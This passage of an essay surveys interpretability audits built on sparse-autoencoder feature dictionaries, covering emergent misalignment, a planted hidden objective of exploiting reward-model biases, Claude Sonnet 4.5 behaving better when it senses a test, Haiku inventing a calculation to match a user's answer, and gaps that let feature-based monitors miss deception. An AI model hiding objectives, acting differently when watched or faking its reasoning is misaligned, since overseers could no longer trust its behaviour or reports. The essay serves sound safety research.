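The feature could also serve as an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the ordinary test found no misalignment until the bad share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. However, it was not very active in models fine-tuned on malicious data written by humans, where misalignment was weaker and less consistent. A low reading doesn't rule out every kind of misalignment.

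A simpler method might also have found the persona. The researchers report that the dictionary let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but they didn't run a timed comparison. Reading a model's written reasoning would have given a strong hint in some cases. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" character. Fixing the problem didn't require the features. In one misaligned model, training on 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to almost zero.

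They also acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could measure it automatically, and the brief fine-tuning had changed little else in the model.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder test by planting an objective in a model and asking teams to find it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model fictional documents about these biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

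Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internals and its training data, and some used sparse autoencoders well. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This comparison can't separate the benefit of the internals from the benefit of the data, though it is often taken as evidence for interpretability. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats searching the training data and examining a model's internals as separate, complementary ways to audit it. The training data in this game included documents describing the biases, so a team could have uncovered much of the answer with a text search, without using any features. A fairer comparison would have included a team with the data but not the internals.

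Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, later examined the same model with 10 million transcoder features. They already knew the model's objective, so their work shows what a dictionary can reveal about a known objective, but not whether an auditor would have found it. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost exclusively on descriptions of the biases. It also fired in each of 100 short chats with the model, whatever the topic. When they removed the formatting that marks a chat, it fired on only one of the same 100 messages.

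They found five more features related to the biases, and suppressed the group to see what changed.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same list | 56% | 0% |

The model also stopped recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient and suggested vegetables instead. But here most of the influence came from other features related to recipes. The researchers concluded that training had also taught the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, separate from its general goal. Conversations with the model could reveal these odd recommendations, but would hardly have shown that it represents the biases in every chat, even when it doesn't act on them.

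*AuditBench*, a larger comparison, gives less reason to prefer internal access. It contains 56 models with 14 types of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't admit to when asked. Looking inside the models sometimes helped an auditing agent, but it did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers. The most effective of these used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were also easier for the agent to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations. Anthropic's game used both kinds of training, so its model may have been easier to audit than one trained on demonstrations alone.

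### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the feeling of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a similar pre-release investigation, which the company believes was the first of its kind for a frontier model. The researchers used a dictionary of features for the middle layer to compare the final model with an early version saved after the main training phase. They don't state the dictionary's size, but one feature is numbered 1,016,802, which suggests that it contains more than a million features.

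They ranked features by how much their strength rose on several sets of prompts. Some sets contained honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence of its misconduct. These are the ten features that rose most on two of the sets. Researchers wrote the labels marked with an asterisk, and a language model wrote most of the others.

| Rank | Synthetic honeypots | Financial crimes |
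|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content* | Sexual roleplay* |
| 2 | AI refusals and cautious language | Requests for harmful instructions |
| 3 | Word fragments | Fake or suspicious content* |
| 4 | Document formatting | Colons after JSON field names |
| 5 | Requests for harmful instructions | Conversational and narrative text |
| 6 | Colons after JSON field names | Technical document formatting |
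| 7 | Ends of polite requests | Personal storytelling in chats |
| 8 | Prompt injection attempts | Informal future plans |
| 9 | Machine-generated text* | Rationalism and AI safety* |
| 10 | JavaScript and related code | Japanese characters and some English words |

Most entries are about formatting or have no obvious connection to the scenario. The researchers concentrated on four features, labelled as fake content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of rationalism and AI safety. They took these as signs of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. This was a judgement, since none of the four labels mentions tests. The sexual roleplay feature also ranked highly on three sets of scenarios, but it wasn't among the features they later suppressed.

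On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured features only while the model read the prompt, so its remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. They then ran 100 of these prompts while suppressing the four features, six related ones found by other means, and four directions made without the dictionary. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of these scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

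This is good evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour on these prompts, but the effect varied a lot. Misbehaviour rose from zero to only one or a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and it stayed at zero on the financial crime scenarios. When the researchers didn't intervene, the features were also weak predictors of when the model would misbehave. The researchers tested this on 1,000 answers from the early version, because the final model mentioned testing too often to provide enough comparison cases.

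Anthropic also points out that the suppressed model never misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 honeypots. But 9 and 11 out of 100 are too close to show that Sonnet 4.5 would still be better if it didn't suspect a test. The sabotage prompts provide stronger evidence, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved on them more than 40% of the time.

A simpler method would probably have led to the same main conclusion. The model was already talking more often about being tested as training progressed, which was one of the two reasons for the investigation. The four directions made without the dictionary also had similar effects. The researchers made one of them by subtracting the model's activation after "The following is a real scenario" from its activation after "The following is a fictional scenario". In longer automated audits, this direction and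 the feature for fake content both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

A second method needed neither features nor activations. It exaggerates the differences between two models' scores for the next token:

$$z_{\mathrm{amplified}} = z_{\mathrm{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{new}} - z_{\mathrm{old}})$$

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, it scores 3 when α is 1. With this change, the model said more often that the scenarios were tests, and often said so earlier in its answer.

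The feature comparison had the advantage of covering many concepts at once. For example, features for factual explanations had become more active on prompts that invite flattery, and a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters had become less active on the honeypots. The comparison showed no increase in features related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic found this mildly reassuring but called the experiments "far from airtight".

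Later models show the same awareness. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. This awareness has had modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A ranking shows which features matter but not how they work together. Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how features lead to one token of a model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the activation at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features across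 all layers.

Each node in the graph is a feature active on a particular token, an input token, a possible output token or an error. The error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. With attention patterns held fixed, the effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is its strength *a<sub>s</sub>* times a weight, and the total input to *t* is the sum of these effects:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

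Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has two inputs, a Texas feature with strength 2 and weight 0.6 and a capital cities feature with strength 3 and weight 0.3. They contribute 1.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.1. If the Austin feature needs a total input of at least 1 to fire, removing the Texas feature would leave only 0.9 and switch it off.

About a hundred features are active on each token, so the graph for a 20-token prompt starts with some 2,000 nodes. A pruning step keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the answer, directly or indirectly. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

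People do the rest by hand. They label the features, which Ameisen and colleagues found more reliable than automatic labels, and combine those that play the same role. The right groups depend on the prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but when the model has to form an acronym, all that matters is that the word begins with D, so the researchers treat them as one. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions or connections, but no method worked in every case.

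According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can sometimes spot the key steps in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. The graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying account takes about four to eight hours of work. The published cases all come from the successful quarter, and even those show only a small part of what the model does.

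In one case, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirms that the intermediate step affects the answer.

Another graph traced how the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

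In a third case, a user asked for help with a calculation and gave an answer they had supposedly worked out by hand. The model couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423, so it worked backwards from the user's answer to invent a value that would fit, and wrote as if it had done the calculation.

All these graphs describe the transcoder's approximation of the model, and the approximation may reach the same answer in a different way than the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original model in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. Experiments on the original model are therefore essential. Not all of these experiments are informative, because the procedure holds some layers at fixed values, and effects within those layers match the graph automatically.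 Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

Simpler methods could have found parts of these results. Earlier studies had already found evidence that models answer some questions in two steps. One can show that the user's answer influences the calculation by changing that answer and checking whether the model's result follows. Lindsey and colleagues also ran this test, and the result did follow, but the test doesn't show how the model reaches its result. The rhyme is the best example of a discovery, because the graph contradicted what the researchers expected. They believe they would not have guessed many of their findings in advance, but acknowledge that they didn't record their guesses beforehand or run a blind comparison.

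### Simple classifiers as a test

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did run a systematic comparison, though on a narrower task (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations. Their 113 datasets included headlines that did or didn't appear on a front page and sentences that were or weren't grammatical.

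For each dataset, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five kinds of classifier that used the activations directly. They mostly tested whether adding SAE probes to the five available methods improved results. They chose the best method for each dataset on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another, so that a lucky result in the first set wouldn't count as an advantage.

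With plenty of data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average accuracy. Adding them didn't help on average when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with many wrong labels, SAE probes had no advantage over logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. They also often performed worse on unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

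An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show that the choice of comparison can produce such an advantage. On 19.6% of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength across the whole text beat ordinary probes that saw only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to use the whole text.

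The usual reply is that detecting known concepts is different from discovering unknown ones, a distinction made by Peng and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. The distinction is sound, and Kantamneni and colleagues say that they don't mean their results as a general case against SAEs. But two of their examples show that a dictionary doesn't automatically have an advantage in discovery either.

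In one investigation, a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature was often right. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time. In another investigation, a feature that helped to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing fired mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

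Both were real discoveries about the data, and the researchers first made them using SAE features. They then found that logistic regression on the activations could have led them to the same conclusions. Still, the dictionary evidently made the problems easier to notice, and on the mislabelled sentences the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

### Are dictionaries still in use?

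Audits in 2026 still use feature dictionaries, but auditors no longer have to start by reading a ranked list of features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of public notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The auditors used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered for a particular action, including features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing.

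Anthropic also used the dictionary for monitoring. According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, an automated system selected features for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. It then checked samples of the model's activity for these features throughout the later stages of training. This is closer to probing than to discovery, because the auditors chose the concepts in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary probes might work just as well, at least when there are enough labelled examples to train them.

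Research on emergent misalignment also still relies on ranked features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers take the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each area of fine-tuning, then choose among them by label. They prioritize labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation and sarcasm, the themes that earlier studies had found. This avoids a lot of steering but makes the method less likely to find a new cause. OpenAI's first search tested features before interpreting them, so it could include ones with unremarkable labels.

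Agents can't yet fully replace people in this work. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives them 20 concepts to find in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The agents design contrasting prompts, search for features that respond to the difference, and test them. They did substantially worse than an expert reference. They often misread their own measurements or confused a concept with the format of the prompts, and some of the features they chose made the model's writing worse.

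Auditors also have more alternatives to dictionaries than they did in 2025. Some now use natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations directly into sentences, alongside features and ordinary conversations with the model.

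## Is the list of features complete and stable?

An audit that uses a dictionary can find only what the dictionary contains. Completeness matters most to researchers who hope to show that a model is safe by checking all its features, but even an ordinary search for "deception" will fail if the dictionary has no such feature. Dictionaries capture common concepts fairly reliably but miss many rare ones. A second training run on the same data also gives a partly different list.

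### London boroughs without a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on concepts that the model clearly knew.

1. They gave the model a phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five strongest features and had Claude write a label for each.
3. A person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept. A label about physicists of the mid-20th century didn't count for Feynman, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just did.

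Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. That leaves about 13 boroughs without one, though the true number may be a little lower because the test misses any feature that is mislabeled or ranks below fifth. The same dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco because of feature splitting, so some of its extra features went to finer detail about a much-discussed city while whole boroughs were still missing.

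Rarer concepts are more likely to be missing. Dividing one by the number of live features gives these thresholds for the three dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold, above which a concept usually has a feature, is only about 12 times lower because so many of its features are dead. The threshold is gradual, so some concepts above it have no feature and some below it do.

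It is unclear whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how often it appears in the text used to train the dictionary or in the text used to train Claude, because the two mixtures were very similar. This matters for safety work because, if the frequency in the dictionary's text determines it, builders could get features for a dangerous subject by adding documents about it. Those documents would help less if the subject was too rare in Claude's training text for Claude to represent it clearly.

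### Reconstruction error

A different measure of completeness is how much of the activation the dictionary can rebuild. Researchers usually report it as explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

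Some of the remainder may be harmless, such as the shrinkage that makes every strength a little too low. Some may belong to concepts that have no feature, or to curved structures that a few straight directions fit only roughly. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that large models spread many features over several layers. A dictionary for one layer would then capture only the part of such a feature that the model has computed by that layer. The percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

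Even a high percentage says little about rare concepts. A feature that fires on a share *p* of tokens with strength *s*, independently of other features, contributes

$$s^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

to the variance. With a strength of 10, a feature that fires on one token in 100 contributes 0.99, while one that fires on one token in a million contributes 0.0001. A dictionary could leave out 9,900 of the rare features and lose no more variance than if it left out the common one. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour should therefore take little comfort from a good reconstruction.

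A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *stefanhex's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a weekend experiment with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of typical activations. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. K-means doesn't break activations into parts, so explaining most of the variance doesn't prove that activations are sums of sparse features. Its author doesn't consider the result evidence for or against SAEs.

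### Absorption leaves gaps under correct-looking labels

A feature on the list can still miss some cases of its concept because of absorption, as when the feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily". In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng and colleagues measured how much a broad feature can lose this way in dictionaries for a Google embedding model. They counted how often the feature for texts that begin with the letter A fired on texts with four different two-letter beginnings.

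| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, separate features had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". The direction of the "ab" feature combined 0.85 of the specific "ab" direction with 0.36 of the general "a" direction. The reconstruction therefore still contained the information about the first letter, but no single feature carried it for all words.

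Suppose a dictionary has one feature for deception in general and another for deception about test results. If the narrow feature has absorbed its cases, so that the general feature no longer fires on them, a monitor that uses only the general feature will miss deception about test results. An auditor can check for this by writing examples of many subtypes of deception and looking for those on which the general feature doesn't fire.

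Absorption at intermediate dictionary sizes may be caused mainly by too strict a limit on active features, which is easier to fix than size. The general "a" feature came back in the largest dictionary, but Peng and colleagues found that the dip also disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at a time as the largest ones.

### A new random seed gives a different list

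If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features, the random weights they start from should have little effect on which features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

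About 42% of features were shared between training runs for a dictionary of about 32,000 features of Pythia-160M, and only 30% for one of 131,000 features of Llama 3 8B. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed more active features per token, and it increased with longer training. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with the older penalty on the total strength of active features. Earlier studies that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features shared between GPT-2 runs.

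Training more dictionaries doesn't quickly complete the list of features. In a set of nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 features per dictionary and more than 100,000 in all, about three times the size of a single dictionary. Many of these unmatched features fire rarely, and their labels score lower on average, but some are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature it was paired with in the other run fires on fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no sign that the legal feature was missing.

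These results seem to undermine the whole idea of a list, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a milder reading. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that another run would contain a similar one:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average probability was about 0.75, but most features were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers compared stable features (at least 0.95) with unstable ones (at most 0.05). Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones.

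The unstable features weren't random, either. Together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, and each run divided up that region differently. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns these:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

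Suppose two dictionaries each contain three feature directions at right angles, and both sets span the same space. If the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, no feature would count as shared. The second dictionary still isn't missing anything that the first one has, although a reader comparing the labels might think it is.

This is fairly reassuring for understanding how the model usually works, but less so for finding rare behaviour, because the measured damage is an average over ordinary text. A feature that matters a great deal in one conversation in a million would look unimportant by that measure.

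Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible features and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, so at least for GPT-2, a dictionary can be made more stable with little loss in reconstruction quality. But further training made some of the features less reproducible again, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

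The amount of training data also affects which features appear. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that matched the larger run for Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match.

| Training tokens | Older design (ReLU) | BatchTopK |
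|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, but the BatchTopK dictionary shared almost none of the full run's features. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off would therefore be much too early to get a reproducible list. It's unclear how much overlap to expect at best, since even two full runs with different seeds wouldn't match completely.

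More features match under a looser standard, which requires only that the encoder and decoder agree on the same partner. At 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK features met this standard, but such partners can be unrelated. In the ReLU dictionaries, for example, a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

### Tests where the true features are known

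To test whether a dictionary is right, researchers build artificial activations from features they choose themselves, because comparing dictionaries with each other can't show whether any of them is right. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind, with 16,384 true features in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time. Some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a child feature can fire only if its parent does.

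The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, enough for at most a quarter of the true features to have one each, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small. The researchers measured how well each learned feature detects the closest true feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was available. The design that picks features one at a time had the best reconstruction but was among the worst at finding true features.

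F1 doesn't measure how many true features were found. Korznikov and colleagues counted those in a smaller test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, where the SAEs also had 3,200 features, enough for all of them. The most common true features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

| SAE design | Variance explained | True features found |
|---|---|---|
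| TopK | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 71% | 7–9% |

Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common ones. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 true features equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only 3, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. So rarity explains much of TopK's failure, but the other designs have a further problem even when all features are equally common.

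Plascencia's dictionaries did worse still. They used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained, and doubling the training time in one setting made no difference. Making the dictionary twice as large as the number of true features helped most, raising the share of those features found from 0.1% to 3.6%. These SAEs used the oldest design without the usual methods for reviving dead features, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for current dictionaries.

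Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that at least some of the fault for SAE failures lies in the SAEs themselves, because they fail in these tests even though the concepts are straight directions by construction. People often suggest that SAEs fail because real models don't store concepts as straight directions, but that can't explain the failures here. I find this convincing, but it doesn't tell us how many features a dictionary for a real model misses. That depends on how common the rare concepts are and how often they occur together, and nobody knows these values for a language model.

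### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that if these features occur in enough different combinations, the set is unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. Under the same condition, a dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

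For example, a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save a word by inventing a single one for both. But to describe a tree alone, they would then have to add a word for the absence of a pavement, using two words where one would do. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient, so a sparse dictionary tends towards them.

Their recovery principle extends this to dictionaries that are too small. Sort the atomic features from most to least common, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of texts in which feature *i* is active. For a dictionary of *m* features, add up the frequencies of everything that doesn't fit:

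$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

If the dictionary comes close enough to the lowest possible error with the right number of active features, it recovers every atomic feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on embedding models from Google and Nvidia.

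| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones | 4,096 features compared with five dictionaries of up to 131,072 | 73% and 69% had a match in every one |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 features | 26–59% shared, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions |
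| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | Spelling, geography and species | Average recovery was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 features, at every level |

The results are evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary. They conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's findings than they first appear to, because a shared core of common features can exist alongside a long tail that changes from run to run. The 4,096-feature dictionary for Google's model has about 3,000 persistent features, which is almost three quarters of that dictionary but equal to only 2% of the largest one. The main disagreement is about what happens as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose saw overlap fall, whereas the atomic theory predicts that a growing share of features will be stable if the builder also chooses the right number of active features.

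The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. Suppose *C* is 1 and frequencies fall with the square of the rank, so the tenth feature is 100 times rarer than the first. Then *T*(*m*) is about 1/*m* of the first feature's frequency, and a dictionary with 131,072 entries is guaranteed to recover only the 362 most common features. If frequencies are instead inversely proportional to rank, as Zipf's law describes for words, and there are ten times as many atomic features as the dictionary can hold, the guarantee covers no features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and report that simulated dictionaries recover far more.

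Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, mainly for search and comparison. Most dictionaries used in audits instead describe a chat model's residual stream, token by token. They name this setting as the natural next test. Until someone runs that test, the theory gives good reason to try larger dictionaries with better-chosen sparsity, but little reason to assume that an existing list is nearly complete.

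### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose the list were complete after all. An auditor might still hope to avoid reading it by checking a random sample. If a share *q* of the features is harmful, the chance that *n* random features include none of them is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

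If a sample of 300 features contains no harmful ones, up to 1% of all features could still be harmful, which is 340,000 features in a dictionary of 34 million. Plascencia applies the same reasoning to the 200 trained SAEs, none of which recovered every true feature, and concludes that the true success rate could be as high as 1.49%.

| Features read, none harmful | Reading time at a minute each | Harmful features that could remain |
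|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 340,000 |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 34,000 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 3,400 |
| 1 million | 8 years | 100 |

The auditor may instead want to be 95% sure of coming across at least one harmful feature, if any exist. If exactly one exists, the chance of coming across it equals the share of the list the auditor reads, so they must read 95% of the list.

| Harmful features in the dictionary | Share to read | Features to read | Time at a minute each |
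|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 32 million | 270 years |
| 10 | 26% | 8.8 million | 73 years |
| 100 | 3% | 1 million | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 | 10 months |

Sampling is therefore useful for estimating something common, such as the share of features with accurate labels, but nearly useless for ruling out something rare. Leaving out dead features helps a little, but if a random sample of 300 from the 12 million live features contained no harmful ones, up to 120,000 live features could still be harmful. Triage can find a harmful feature much faster than random reading, but it gives no such bound on the features it ranks low, because it doesn't choose features at random.

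The calculation also assumes that the auditor always recognises a harmful feature. If the auditor recognises only half of them, up to 2% of the list, or 680,000 features, could still be harmful after a clean sample of 300. Wrong labels, missing examples and absorption all make recognition less likely. The bound also applies only to features in the dictionary, so no amount of sampling would have found the missing London boroughs.

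## Can a model be read without a feature list?

Gaps in the feature list, such as the missing London boroughs, would matter less if researchers could read an activation without a learned dictionary. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and activation oracles answer questions about it. Researchers at Goodfire argue that the model's own neurons are readable enough to make a learned dictionary unnecessary. All three approaches avoid these gaps but have other weaknesses.

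### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer writes a text about an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An NLA describes the whole activation, whereas SAEVerbalizer describes the features of an existing dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

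1. Run the target model on a text, take one token's activation *h* at a middle or later layer, and rescale it to length one.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One special token in the prompt stands for the vector. Replace the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation, multiplied by a constant.
3. Let the verbalizer write its text *z*, usually four or five short passages.
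4. Give *z* to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. A learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into an estimate *ĥ*(*z*).
5. Measure the error.

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Both models train to reduce this error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with *h* as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the better ones more likely.

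Suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6), the direction for Korean text in the invented dictionary. The reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.8) from a text about Korean history, for an error of 0.08, and (1, 0) from a text about web servers, for an error of 0.40. The average reward is −0.24, so training makes the first text more likely and the second less likely. Training also moves the reconstructor's estimates for both texts closer to (0.8, 0.6).

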